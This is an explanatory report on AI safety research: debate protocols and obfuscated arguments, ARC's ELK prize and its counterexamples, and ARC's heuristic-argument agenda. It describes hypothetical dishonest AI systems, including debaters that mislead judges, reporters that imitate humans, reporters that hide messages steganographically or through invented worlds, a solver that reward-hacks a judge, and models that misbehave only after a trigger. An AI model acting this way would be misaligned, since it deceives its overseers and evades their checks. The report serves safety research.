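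| Rely on two claims when the honest debater knows that one is false but not which | The honest debater judges the second claim on the assumption that the first is true |

A scoring system for probabilities can look reasonable and still reward lying. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 98% of the time. The honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and whoever is closer to the outcome wins. The dishonest debater then wins 98% of the time. The team instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, relative to the honest one when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09 per claim.

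### An argument that neither side can fault

One problem remained despite all these rules. The team first encountered it in 2019, when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. The honest side argued that without friction they must, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw.

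Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but only a few steps are wrong and neither knows which.

Suppose the dishonest debater splits a false claim into 100 steps that must all hold, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. A judge who checks one step at random will find it sound 99 times in 100. The judge would have to check 95 steps for a 95% chance of finding the mistake, and debate was supposed to make so much checking unnecessary.

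The judge can't reject every long argument of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. All 100 steps might be right, while a dishonest opponent insists that one is wrong but can't say which. Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, a vague objection and a random check that finds nothing.

Recursing into sub-arguments saves work only if a debater knows where the mistake is. Suppose the debaters arrange the 100 steps in ten groups of ten. A debater who knows where the mistake is can reach it in two choices. One who doesn't has a one in ten chance of picking the right group and then a one in ten chance of picking the right step, so the overall chance is still one in 100.

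Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it's the implication, and otherwise it's A. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. The dishonest debater can then split each assertion in a similar way, and after seven rounds there are 128 claims, of which one is false.

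Another of their examples involves RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. An opponent who always knew which half of the claim was false could find a factor by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater might be able to explain that a mistake in the proof of the test would be much easier to find than a factor.

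### How strong the evidence was

As far as the team could tell, it could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question it had been studying. Honest arguments were also long. The team drew two of them as trees, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on one of the smallest claims.

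Neither account gives the number of debates or how often the judges were right, so readers can't tell how far the team was from its 90% target or how many debates the dishonest side won by obfuscation. One reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments, and the answer was "not systematically", so a better physicist might have found them.

The logical recipe is much better supported, because anyone can check it by hand. The team described a negative result as a clear problem that affects a whole class of questions, and the recipe fits that description. It can't show how often a trained AI could build such an argument about something that matters. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents a collection of solutions with errors marked by experts, mentions the problem and refers readers to a later debate study for other views on how relevant it is.

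Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if random checking would have exposed a flaw. An argument might meet this condition by being short or by being robust enough to survive a few mistakes. For instance, suppose a conclusion fails only when at least 20 of its 100 supporting claims are false. If it does fail, checking 14 claims at random will find a false one more than 95% of the time.

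Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate would work for a much larger class of problems. Cross-examination had extended the theoretical result from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. For debaters with limited computing power, they now expected debate to work only for problems in MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check.

Readers suggested fixes, including debating whether an argument was obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's suspicion might come from a feel for physics gained over many problems, which is hard to justify to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano turned to methods for trusting what a model has learned from data, and thought machine learning experiments or theory would help more with this than further debates between people.

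### A protocol aimed at the failure

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion and having the debaters write out the whole argument. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, the version a human could follow may be impossibly long even when the AI's own reasoning is short. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to get recursion back in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which cites the December 2020 post for the problem and illustrates it with prime factors.

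In *prover-estimator debate*, the honest side only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, whereas in the earlier debates it had to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her answer into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim further, and her winnings depend on how far Bob's new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human's judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

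Take the 100-step argument again, with a human judging whichever step Alice picks. Bob doesn't know which step is wrong, so he says that exactly one is and gives each a 99% chance of being right. Alice picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if it is wrong. Since she doesn't know where the mistake is either, her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

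Obfuscation no longer earns her anything, and Bob never had to find the mistake.

Suppose that Alice is honest and all 100 steps are right. Bob can give the same estimates and say that her conclusion is false. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she picks, she gains only 0.01, so Bob loses almost nothing despite being completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring honest arguments to be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

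probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that the argument can tolerate mistakes. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the studies do. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong for her claim to fail. Failure would be certain only if each of the 40 had at least a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A single mistake is enough to break the 100-step argument, so its ρ is 100.

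The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. If ρ is 4 and Bob is off by 40 percentage points about the conclusion, he must be off by at least 10 points about some subclaim. Alice can follow that error into the next round, where each point is worth four times as much, so Bob can't get away with splitting a large lie into many small ones. In principle this also works when ρ is 100, but then AIs in training would learn no faster than if someone checked steps at random.

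### What the protocol gives up

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest Alice can't gain on average, even by using an unstable argument. But if an honest Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, which they describe as erring on the side of safety.

Prover-estimator debate leaves half of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 problem unsolved. They wanted to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that a few mistakes could also ruin, but prover-estimator debate rejects both. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use debate for less exact claims.

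The theorem also gives little guidance on how to train Bob. It shows that a good strategy for him exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims, this factor is already about a billion, so a real debate would have to split a 100-step argument over several rounds.

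The main theorem in the original 2025 version contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and became coauthors on the July 2026 revision.

### Tests and a successor

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with the protocol. They used questions about long reading passages and Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

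Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but their experiment can't establish that. They list small models and shallow debates among its limitations, and the labels they trained on were noisy. They also never tested an obfuscated argument. The result is inconclusive, and they say it doesn't refute the protocol.

Google DeepMind has had more success with a simpler kind of debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes training one model to solve competition mathematics problems while another criticized its solutions and a third judged them. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy without a critic and the best accuracy from training on the true answers. But the critic also tried to sway the judge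 with bold type and capital letters, and the researchers had to limit the length of its criticism to get these results. The debates didn't recurse into subclaims, so they didn't test the 2020 problem.

In October 2026 the three researchers who had corrected the theorem published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can object that Alice's argument depends too heavily on single claims. If he can show this, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

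In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 40 studies that Alice says are favorable. If she is lying about the majority, at least ten of them don't support her, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking one. If the debate has three levels of arguments like this, his chance of ending on a false claim is at least one in 64, even though there are 216,000 claims at the bottom. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average like the earlier one.

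Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To handle honest but fragile arguments, researchers would need to assume more about how people judge. This supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that debate could be trusted only where random checking would find a flaw.

### Why others could build on it

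Some of this continuity is due to Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, was one of the main researchers on the 2019 experiments, and helped design prover-estimator debate. Barnes also asked the prover-estimator team about the stability requirement. So the later work doesn't show that someone unconnected to the original team could have started from the posts alone, though Chen, Li and Xun later joined it from universities.

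The problem also drew attention well beyond this group. Dozens of forum posts link to the December account, among them a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute and progress updates from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes ways around the problem as an active research area.

People mostly reused the argument. Barnes and Christiano had reduced a year of messy debates to a situation they could describe in a paragraph, much as the Alignment Research Center later did with counterexamples in its ELK prize. They named it and separated it from the problems they had already fixed. They also identified the assumption that had failed, that debaters have unlimited computing power, so theorists knew that a new protocol could not rely on it.

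The experiments were harder to reuse. A reader asked whether the team would release its questions and arguments as a dataset, and others found that links in the post led to private documents.

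## The Alignment Research Center's report on its ELK prize

OpenAI's debate project left an argument that theorists could check by hand, so they could build on the project. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), run by Paul Christiano, relied on such arguments from the start. In January and February 2022 it offered cash prizes for progress on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. Nobody solved the problem, and ARC's *ELK prize results* mostly describes how the proposals could fail.

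### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that holds a diamond to explain the problem. An AI operates the vault's locks, traps and other machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of what the machinery does.

The AI's core is a *predictor*, a model that uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to the second model. The danger is that the best-looking video may come from actions that let the diamond disappear and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

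To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the trick in its activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a *reporter*, a second component that reads those activations and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

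Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The *direct translator* bases its answer on what the predictor represents about the room. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
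| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can't include the last row, because the labelers would get it wrong. Both reporters are perfect on the other two rows. If the labelers make a mistake in the training data, the human simulator has the lower training error because it copies the mistake.

Direct translation may also be a lot of work. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, so the translator would have to search all those points for a diamond and decide which human category its location belongs to. In harder cases the predictor's concepts have no simple relation to human ones, which ARC calls an *ontology mismatch*.

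### Proposal and counterexample

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker, though one researcher can play both sides. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a *test case*, which is a way the predictor and the humans might reason, and a bad reporter that the training could produce in that case. The builder can reply that the test case contradicts itself, or that training would find the honest reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new proposal, even if the test case is unlikely.

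In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the videos. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copies this observer makes errors in training. The breaker answers with a reporter that copies an observer who checks all hundred. This reporter makes no avoidable errors in training but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands.

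The builder then has AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a good predictor might take much less computing than explaining everything it has learned. That possibility defeats the proposal, because ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the computing needed to train the AI.

In a counterexample, the model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. A reporter qualifies if it answers that the diamond is in the room when the predictor has just predicted the video by working out that a fake will replace the diamond. A reporter that hesitates over a borderline case of tampering doesn't qualify.

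Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for caring about the worst case. They feared that a method suited to human-level AI might fail once AI passed that level, before anyone could develop another. They also thought they could try out ideas faster on simple imaginary cases than through experiments.

Since both reporters fit the training data, many proposals add a penalty to the training objective:

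total loss = error on labelled questions + λ × *R*(reporter)

The builder chooses the penalty *R*, hoping it will be larger for human simulators than for the direct translator, and λ sets its weight. The breaker needs only one bad reporter that fits the data and has a penalty no larger than the direct translator's.

### What a proposal had to do to win

The contest based its prize rule on this game. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine properties of the imaginary world that make ELK hard. For example, direct translation can be arbitrarily complex, simulating a human is much easier, and the predictor may be able to predict what people will believe before it has worked out the truth. A proposal had to handle all nine properties at once or show that some of them were impossible.

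ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal it could defeat only by adding something new to this list. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't already considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could also earn money for a new counterexample to their own proposal.

Some of the nine properties came from ideas that people had sent in before the contest. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* traces those ideas to the hopes that other sensors or experiments would expose tampering and that hidden tampering would resemble the visible kind. The contest list rules out both hopes by allowing for tampering that no later action could reveal, and for tampering that has nothing in common with the visible kind as far as a human could tell. ARC paid four people a total of $11,000 for these earlier proposals.

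In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports eight winners but lists only seven people who received money. The eighth may be Holden Karnofsky, whose proposals would have earned $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, and none came close to the $50,000 maximum.

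### Rewarding sensitivity to the world

The human simulator gives the same answers in two situations that produce the same video, but the direct translator does not. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or change more when the predictor's activations change.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. Suppose 1,000 videos look the same, and in 50 of them a robber has taken the diamond and left a picture. The direct translator says "no" in those 50 cases. Suppose also that a person watching such a video would put the chance of theft at 5%. A bad reporter can use the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers and say "no" 5% of the time. Both sets of answers then have the same variance:

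0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

But on average, only two or three of the bad reporter's 50 alarms would be for real thefts. Training wouldn't reveal the problem, because it uses only cases people are confident about, and in those cases there is nothing to randomize.

Training favors this reporter only if imitating a person and adding randomness is simpler and faster than direct translation. That assumption was already on the contest's list, so the best proposals of this kind received honorable mentions rather than full prizes. If direct translation turned out to be simple and fast in real models, the counterexample would no longer be persuasive.

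### Making the reporter useful to another AI

Random answers carry little useful information, so many entrants proposed rewarding useful ones. In the most common version, a second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter scores well if the guesses are accurate. A human simulator should do badly because its answers leave out everything the camera missed. This idea accounts for 16 of the 29 entries on ARC's list of winners by family.

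One way around it is *steganography*, hiding a message inside innocent text. A reporter with four ways of saying "yes" can convey two bits through its choice of wording, because 2² = 4. Over 50 questions, its wording can convey 100 bits, while honest yes-or-no answers could convey at most 50. The second AI could learn to read the code, and the answers could still be false. ARC thought a reporter would nearly always have some such channel, so proposals that failed this way also got only honorable mentions.

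The proposals that won full prizes tried to close the channel. In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022) proposed making the predictor question the reporter and rely on its answers. A reporter that only simulated people would then make predictions worse whenever good ones required knowledge that people lacked. To stop the two components from developing a private code, they would penalize long or unpredictable answers, and any questions and answers that did not sound human. They acknowledged that this might make the system less competitive. A reader doubted that steganography had an easy solution, and the reply was that these penalties would prevent simple steganography but not solve the general case.

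Other entrants added consistency checks. If the reporter's answer is that a robber took the diamond, its answers about how the robber got in and where the diamond is now must be compatible with that, so making up each answer separately no longer works.

ARC replied with a reporter that invents an entire world, internally consistent and consistent with the video, and encodes the message in its choice of world. It might, for example, use invented facts about the far side of the moon, which have no bearing on the vault. A developer could ban irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts undetermined, including whether anyone has tampered.

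ARC conceded that a reporter might have no practical way to encode much information this way. The counterexample works only if the reporter can, which ARC considered a substantial new assumption, so it paid full prizes to the proposals that forced it to make that assumption. The proposals' failure shows that usefulness to another AI doesn't guarantee honesty, but not that a trained reporter would ever learn such a code.

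### Requiring continuity

Sam Marks is the only winner listed for the next idea, and he received $20,000 in the first round. In the example, a robber covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, and half as long in each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, it takes 1/512 of a second and goes up entirely between two frames of the video.

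What happens in the ninth and tenth attempts is almost the same, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine, where a viewer can see the trick, and then switches to saying that it is safe. A training penalty could target this jump:

*R* = average difference between answers when two sets of activations are close together

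Close activations can describe very different situations. ARC imagined a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. The sentences "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, but a faithful translation has to give opposite answers for them. The direct translator could then have the larger penalty.

Training the predictor to use a smoother representation would not be enough either. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put the ball somewhere completely different a few seconds later, for instance if it now just makes it over a hill. ARC could not find a definition of continuity that reliably favored the direct translator, and had not seen one in the submissions.

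The pessimistic assumption here is about how the predictor's activations are arranged. Researchers could partly test it on an existing model by checking how often small changes in activations go with large changes in the situation they represent. A favorable result would make the method more attractive for that model, but the method would still fail ARC's standard because a future predictor might work differently.

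### Training a sequence of reporters

Beth Barnes, who had worked on the debate experiments, and Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, shared a prize for a version of the next idea. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more advanced than the last, and adapt the reporter at each stage, instead of training one reporter for a very advanced predictor. They would penalize the complexity of each change rather than the complexity of the whole reporter.

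A hypothetical example shows why this could help. Suppose a direct translator for the final predictor has a complexity of 1,000 and a human simulator has a complexity of 100. If developers train a single reporter and penalize complexity, they get the simulator. Suppose they instead train the reporter in 50 stages, starting from a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest way to answer. If updating the translator adds 20 units of complexity at each stage, and replacing it with a simulator would add about 100, the reporter stays honest throughout.

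ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of predicting. It could start by averaging the two:

prediction = (1 − *w*) × old method + *w* × new method

With *w* = 0.001, the predictor has hardly changed, but the direct translator already needs a complete second translator for the new method. If the penalty for that translator is 300 and the penalty for a human simulator for the new method is 100, training will add the simulator. The resulting reporter is honest about whatever the predictor still computes in the old way and dishonest about the rest.

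ARC illustrated two such methods with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. One predictor might track every cell, while another might track *gliders*, small patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no natural method between the two.

ARC considered the objection that a predictor using both methods would need its own way of converting between them, which the reporter could use. It replied that the predictor might gain more by improving the new method than by learning to convert. This reply adds another assumption to an argument that already relies on several. ARC says the assumption is easy to make but doesn't argue that it is likely to be true.

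The counterexample also matters outside the contest because, as ARC notes, many machine learning researchers expect a system trained to be honest early on to stay honest. They reason that dishonesty would require a bigger change than honesty does. A sudden switch to new concepts would be a reason to doubt this expectation, and researchers could look for such a switch during training.

### The other proposals

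ARC answered many more ideas in the same way, some in only a paragraph or two.

| Proposal | How a bad reporter could get around it |
|---|---|
| Penalize the reporter for using many of the predictor's activations | Fewer activations may be needed to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's activations before the reporter sees them | The compressed version records what a human would believe |
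| Change the activations until the reporter gives a different answer, then check that its other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the change, treats it as a code for an imaginary scenario, and answers as a person would in that scenario |
| Let the predictor hand some of its work to an AI that reasons as humans do | The predictor describes a made-up world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation it needs |
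| Train several reporters and keep those that agree | Human simulators may agree with each other too |

### What a counterexample proves

A counterexample shows that a method doesn't work in every possible case, but not how often it would fail. ARC told entrants that the situations it described might never arise in practice. The failures in ARC's report are therefore hypothetical, unlike those at Redwood and DeepMind. Redwood's classifier missed the exploding eyes when it was tested, but nobody has trained a reporter that communicates through invented facts about the moon.

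The 197 unsuccessful proposals do not show that ELK is impossible. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped that the game would end either with a method that worked on paper or with a test case that defeated every method they could think of. Such a test case would only show that they had run out of ideas, unless someone turned it into a proof.

Many of ARC's counterexamples also share the assumption that simulating a human is much simpler or faster than translating honestly, so they are less independent than they look. Showing that the assumption fails for a broad class of models would revive several families of proposals at once. The contest rules invited arguments that some of the pessimistic properties were impossible or inconsistent, but the results post doesn't describe any successful ones.

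In a later review posted under the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) announcement of the ELK report, a contest participant called the focus on the worst case strange. The participant said it seemed more natural to rank proposals by how much they would reduce the chance of disaster, and asked what ARC would do if powerful AI were two years away and the worst case remained unsolved.

The worst-case rule was practical for a contest because it gave the judges a definite question to ask about each entry. Ranking entries by probability would have required them to estimate how real future models will represent the world, which nobody knew how to do. But the participant was right that the results give little help to a developer choosing a method to try. ARC comments only occasionally on practical prospects. It said that compressing the predictor's activations seemed to make it harder for a bad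 reporter to succeed, and that in practice the best compressor would probably translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

### ARC's reflections on the contest

ARC assesses the contest itself in only a few sentences. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most of them explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

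That conflicts somewhat with the contest announcement, in which ARC wrote that there were many possible strategies and that it had explored only a small fraction of them. There may be fewer distinct ideas than ARC thought, which would be mildly bad news about the problem. Or entrants may have followed the same directions because they had all read the same long report, with the same examples and advice. ARC had told them, for instance, that better training data alone probably wouldn't be enough. The contest can't show which explanation is right, because no group of entrants worked on the problem without reading the report.

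Ideas also spread between entrants. David Dalrymple, who had won $5,000 for an earlier proposal, wrote under ARC's announcement of the first-round winners that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit by *Shapley value*, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first and half the value if it comes second, so its average contribution is a quarter. Dalrymple suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the prize, and believed it had done so.

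ARC admitted that it had made many uncertain judgments and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It apologized for any mistakes but said it didn't have time to correct them. It also warned that failing to win was not a reliable sign of a proposal's value.

Some proposals let the reporter choose which activations to look at and penalized it for using too many. ARC's counterexample to these proposals had the same structure as one in the 2021 report but was not technically identical, so ARC was unsure whether it counted as "new" and whether the proposals had earned a prize. Most of them had other ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample, so ARC did not have to decide.

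### What the results leave out

ARC did not publish all the submissions, though it encouraged entrants to post their own. It said the families of proposals in its report covered about 90% of the submissions. Readers therefore can't check whether the proposals converged or whether ARC grouped together ideas that differed in important ways. This matters more than in most contests because a proposal that failed because of a far-fetched counterexample might still be worth testing.

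ARC also didn't publish a record of the judging. It gave the amount of each first-round prize, but for the full contest it listed the winners by family of proposal, without amounts. It didn't say who judged each entry, how often the judges disagreed, or which entries the change in standards affected.

ARC also gave no figure for staff time. It had about two researchers when it launched the contest, and it offered to answer questions and comment on rough outlines as well as judge the entries. Even at one hour each, judging the 197 proposals would have taken one person about five weeks.

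Before the ELK prize, Christiano had organized the AI Alignment Prize with Mowshowitz and Slepnev. *From Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round* declared the first round a success after it received over 40 entries. LessWrong's page on the prize lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries for the four rounds. The organizers publicly discussed the decline, noting problems that included a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time.

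In the ELK results, ARC doesn't say whether the new ideas were worth $274,000 and the time it spent, or whether it would run the contest again. It also doesn't revisit the forecast in the 2021 report, where Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. ARC later moved on to related work such as mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason.

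### Finding and training researchers

ARC wanted the contest to produce new methods and to help it find people to hire. According to the contest rules, a major purpose was also to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, which is why ARC paid for ideas it had already thought of and encouraged entrants to ask "dumb" questions.

Convergence was less of a disappointment for that purpose, because someone who independently arrives at an idea ARC had considered has shown that they can do the kind of work ARC does. One ARC employee suggested that a person with a technical degree but no alignment background might be a good fit for the field if they could produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours, including time to read the report. The employee added that failing to do so didn't show that someone was a poor fit. Karnofsky, who has little formal technical education but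 had talked about AI safety for years, took 20 to 30 hours.

A participant who reviewed the ELK report under ARC's announcement gave the most detailed account of how the contest affected people. The reviewer had recently moved to Berkeley and found watching proposals fail the most valuable part, because it showed how ARC thinks. In early 2022, people there discussed training strategies over lunch and dinner and held weekend retreats on ELK, and many junior researchers used ELK to find out whether they were suited to theoretical work. The reviewer invited a friend to come work on the contest, and the friend later moved to Berkeley and became a research resident at Anthropic.

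One reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500, but was sympathetic to the argument that so much attention to one problem had reduced independent thinking. Many people were left unsure how ELK fitted into a larger plan, or whether solving it would solve alignment as a whole. Another reviewer, who admitted giving up after the first few pages, praised the report as a model of how to present a concrete problem.

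One unsuccessful entrant wrote under the first-round announcement that they had spent a lot of time in what seemed to be blind alleys but had learned a few basics of modern machine learning. All these accounts come from people who chose to comment, so they probably represent those who enjoyed the contest better than those who gave up on it.

Several winners later did well-known alignment research. Marks, then studying pure mathematics at Harvard, received his doctorate in May 2023 and moved to interpretability. Hoagy Cunningham became the first author of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The contest may have encouraged them, but it may also have attracted people who were already entering the field. Others, such as Barnes and Thomas, worked in the field before the contest. To measure the effect on careers, ARC would have had to follow up with both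 winners and unsuccessful entrants, and its report on the prize gives no sign that it planned to.

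## A former researcher's account of the work that followed the ELK prize

In ARC's counterexamples, a dishonest reporter gives the right answers during training but for the wrong reasons. After the contest, ARC set out to find the reasons behind a model's behavior and write them down in a form a computer could use.

David Matolcsi worked on this research as a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he no longer believed ARC's plan would work. He described the plan and what he thought was wrong with it in a sequence of three forum posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025). ARC is still pursuing a version of the plan.

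### Heuristic arguments

ARC didn't expect people to be able to understand a full explanation of a large model or prove much about one. It wanted arguments that were weaker than proofs and that a computer could find by itself. A *heuristic argument* estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of *n* had nothing to do with that of *n* + 2, the chance that both are prime would be

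(1/13.8)² ≈ 0.0052

or about 5.2 in 1,000. But if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, and allowing for that doubles the estimate to 10.5 in 1,000. A similar correction for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 7.9, and corrections for all the larger primes bring it to about 6.9. None of this is a proof, and another argument could still change the number.

For a neural network, the argument would start from simple assumptions about the activations and then correct for the correlations that the weights create. Christiano, Neyman and Xu published a first attempt at general rules for such arguments in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

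ARC's plan relied on the conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than a statement of the fact. ARC called this the *no-coincidence principle*. Matolcsi found it dubious. One awkward case was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the explanation.

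### Two uses for an explanation

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* applies most directly to ELK. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes how developers start with cases where they are sure nobody has tampered with the cameras. They find a heuristic argument for why the predictor shows a diamond in those cases, perhaps one about light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the usual argument no longer applies. The system therefore raises an alarm, and developers don't have to train a reporter to answer honestly.

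ARC hoped the same method would catch a model that behaves well in training because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. The model's good behavior in training and its later misbehavior might have different explanations, even if both used the same parts of the network.

*Low probability estimation* is for failures too rare to find by testing. A model *M* receives inputs *x* from some source *D*, and a detector *C* outputs 1 if the model's response is catastrophic. The aim is to estimate

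*P* = probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1, for a random *x* from *D*

Suppose developers can run only 10,000 tests and see no failures. The true failure rate could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of ordinary testing beforehand would reveal this.

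Knowing how the system works could reduce the number of samples needed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that fires only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

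The connection with ELK is looser here, because the detector must already be able to recognize a catastrophe. A detector that relied on the cameras would miss the stolen diamond. According to Matolcsi, ARC hoped that explanations good enough for either use would eventually lead to a solution to ELK.

### What needs explaining

Matolcsi worried most about what he called *empirical regularities*. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. The full reason involves an election and the history that led up to it, none of which is in the network, so an explanation of the model has to accept the pairing as a brute fact.

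But if brute facts are allowed, someone could also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. That behavior could hide deception, so ARC needed a rule that would accept the first fact but require an explanation of the second. Matolcsi wrote that the team often postponed its hardest questions until it had found such a rule, and that it was avoiding the search for one because it didn't know how to begin.

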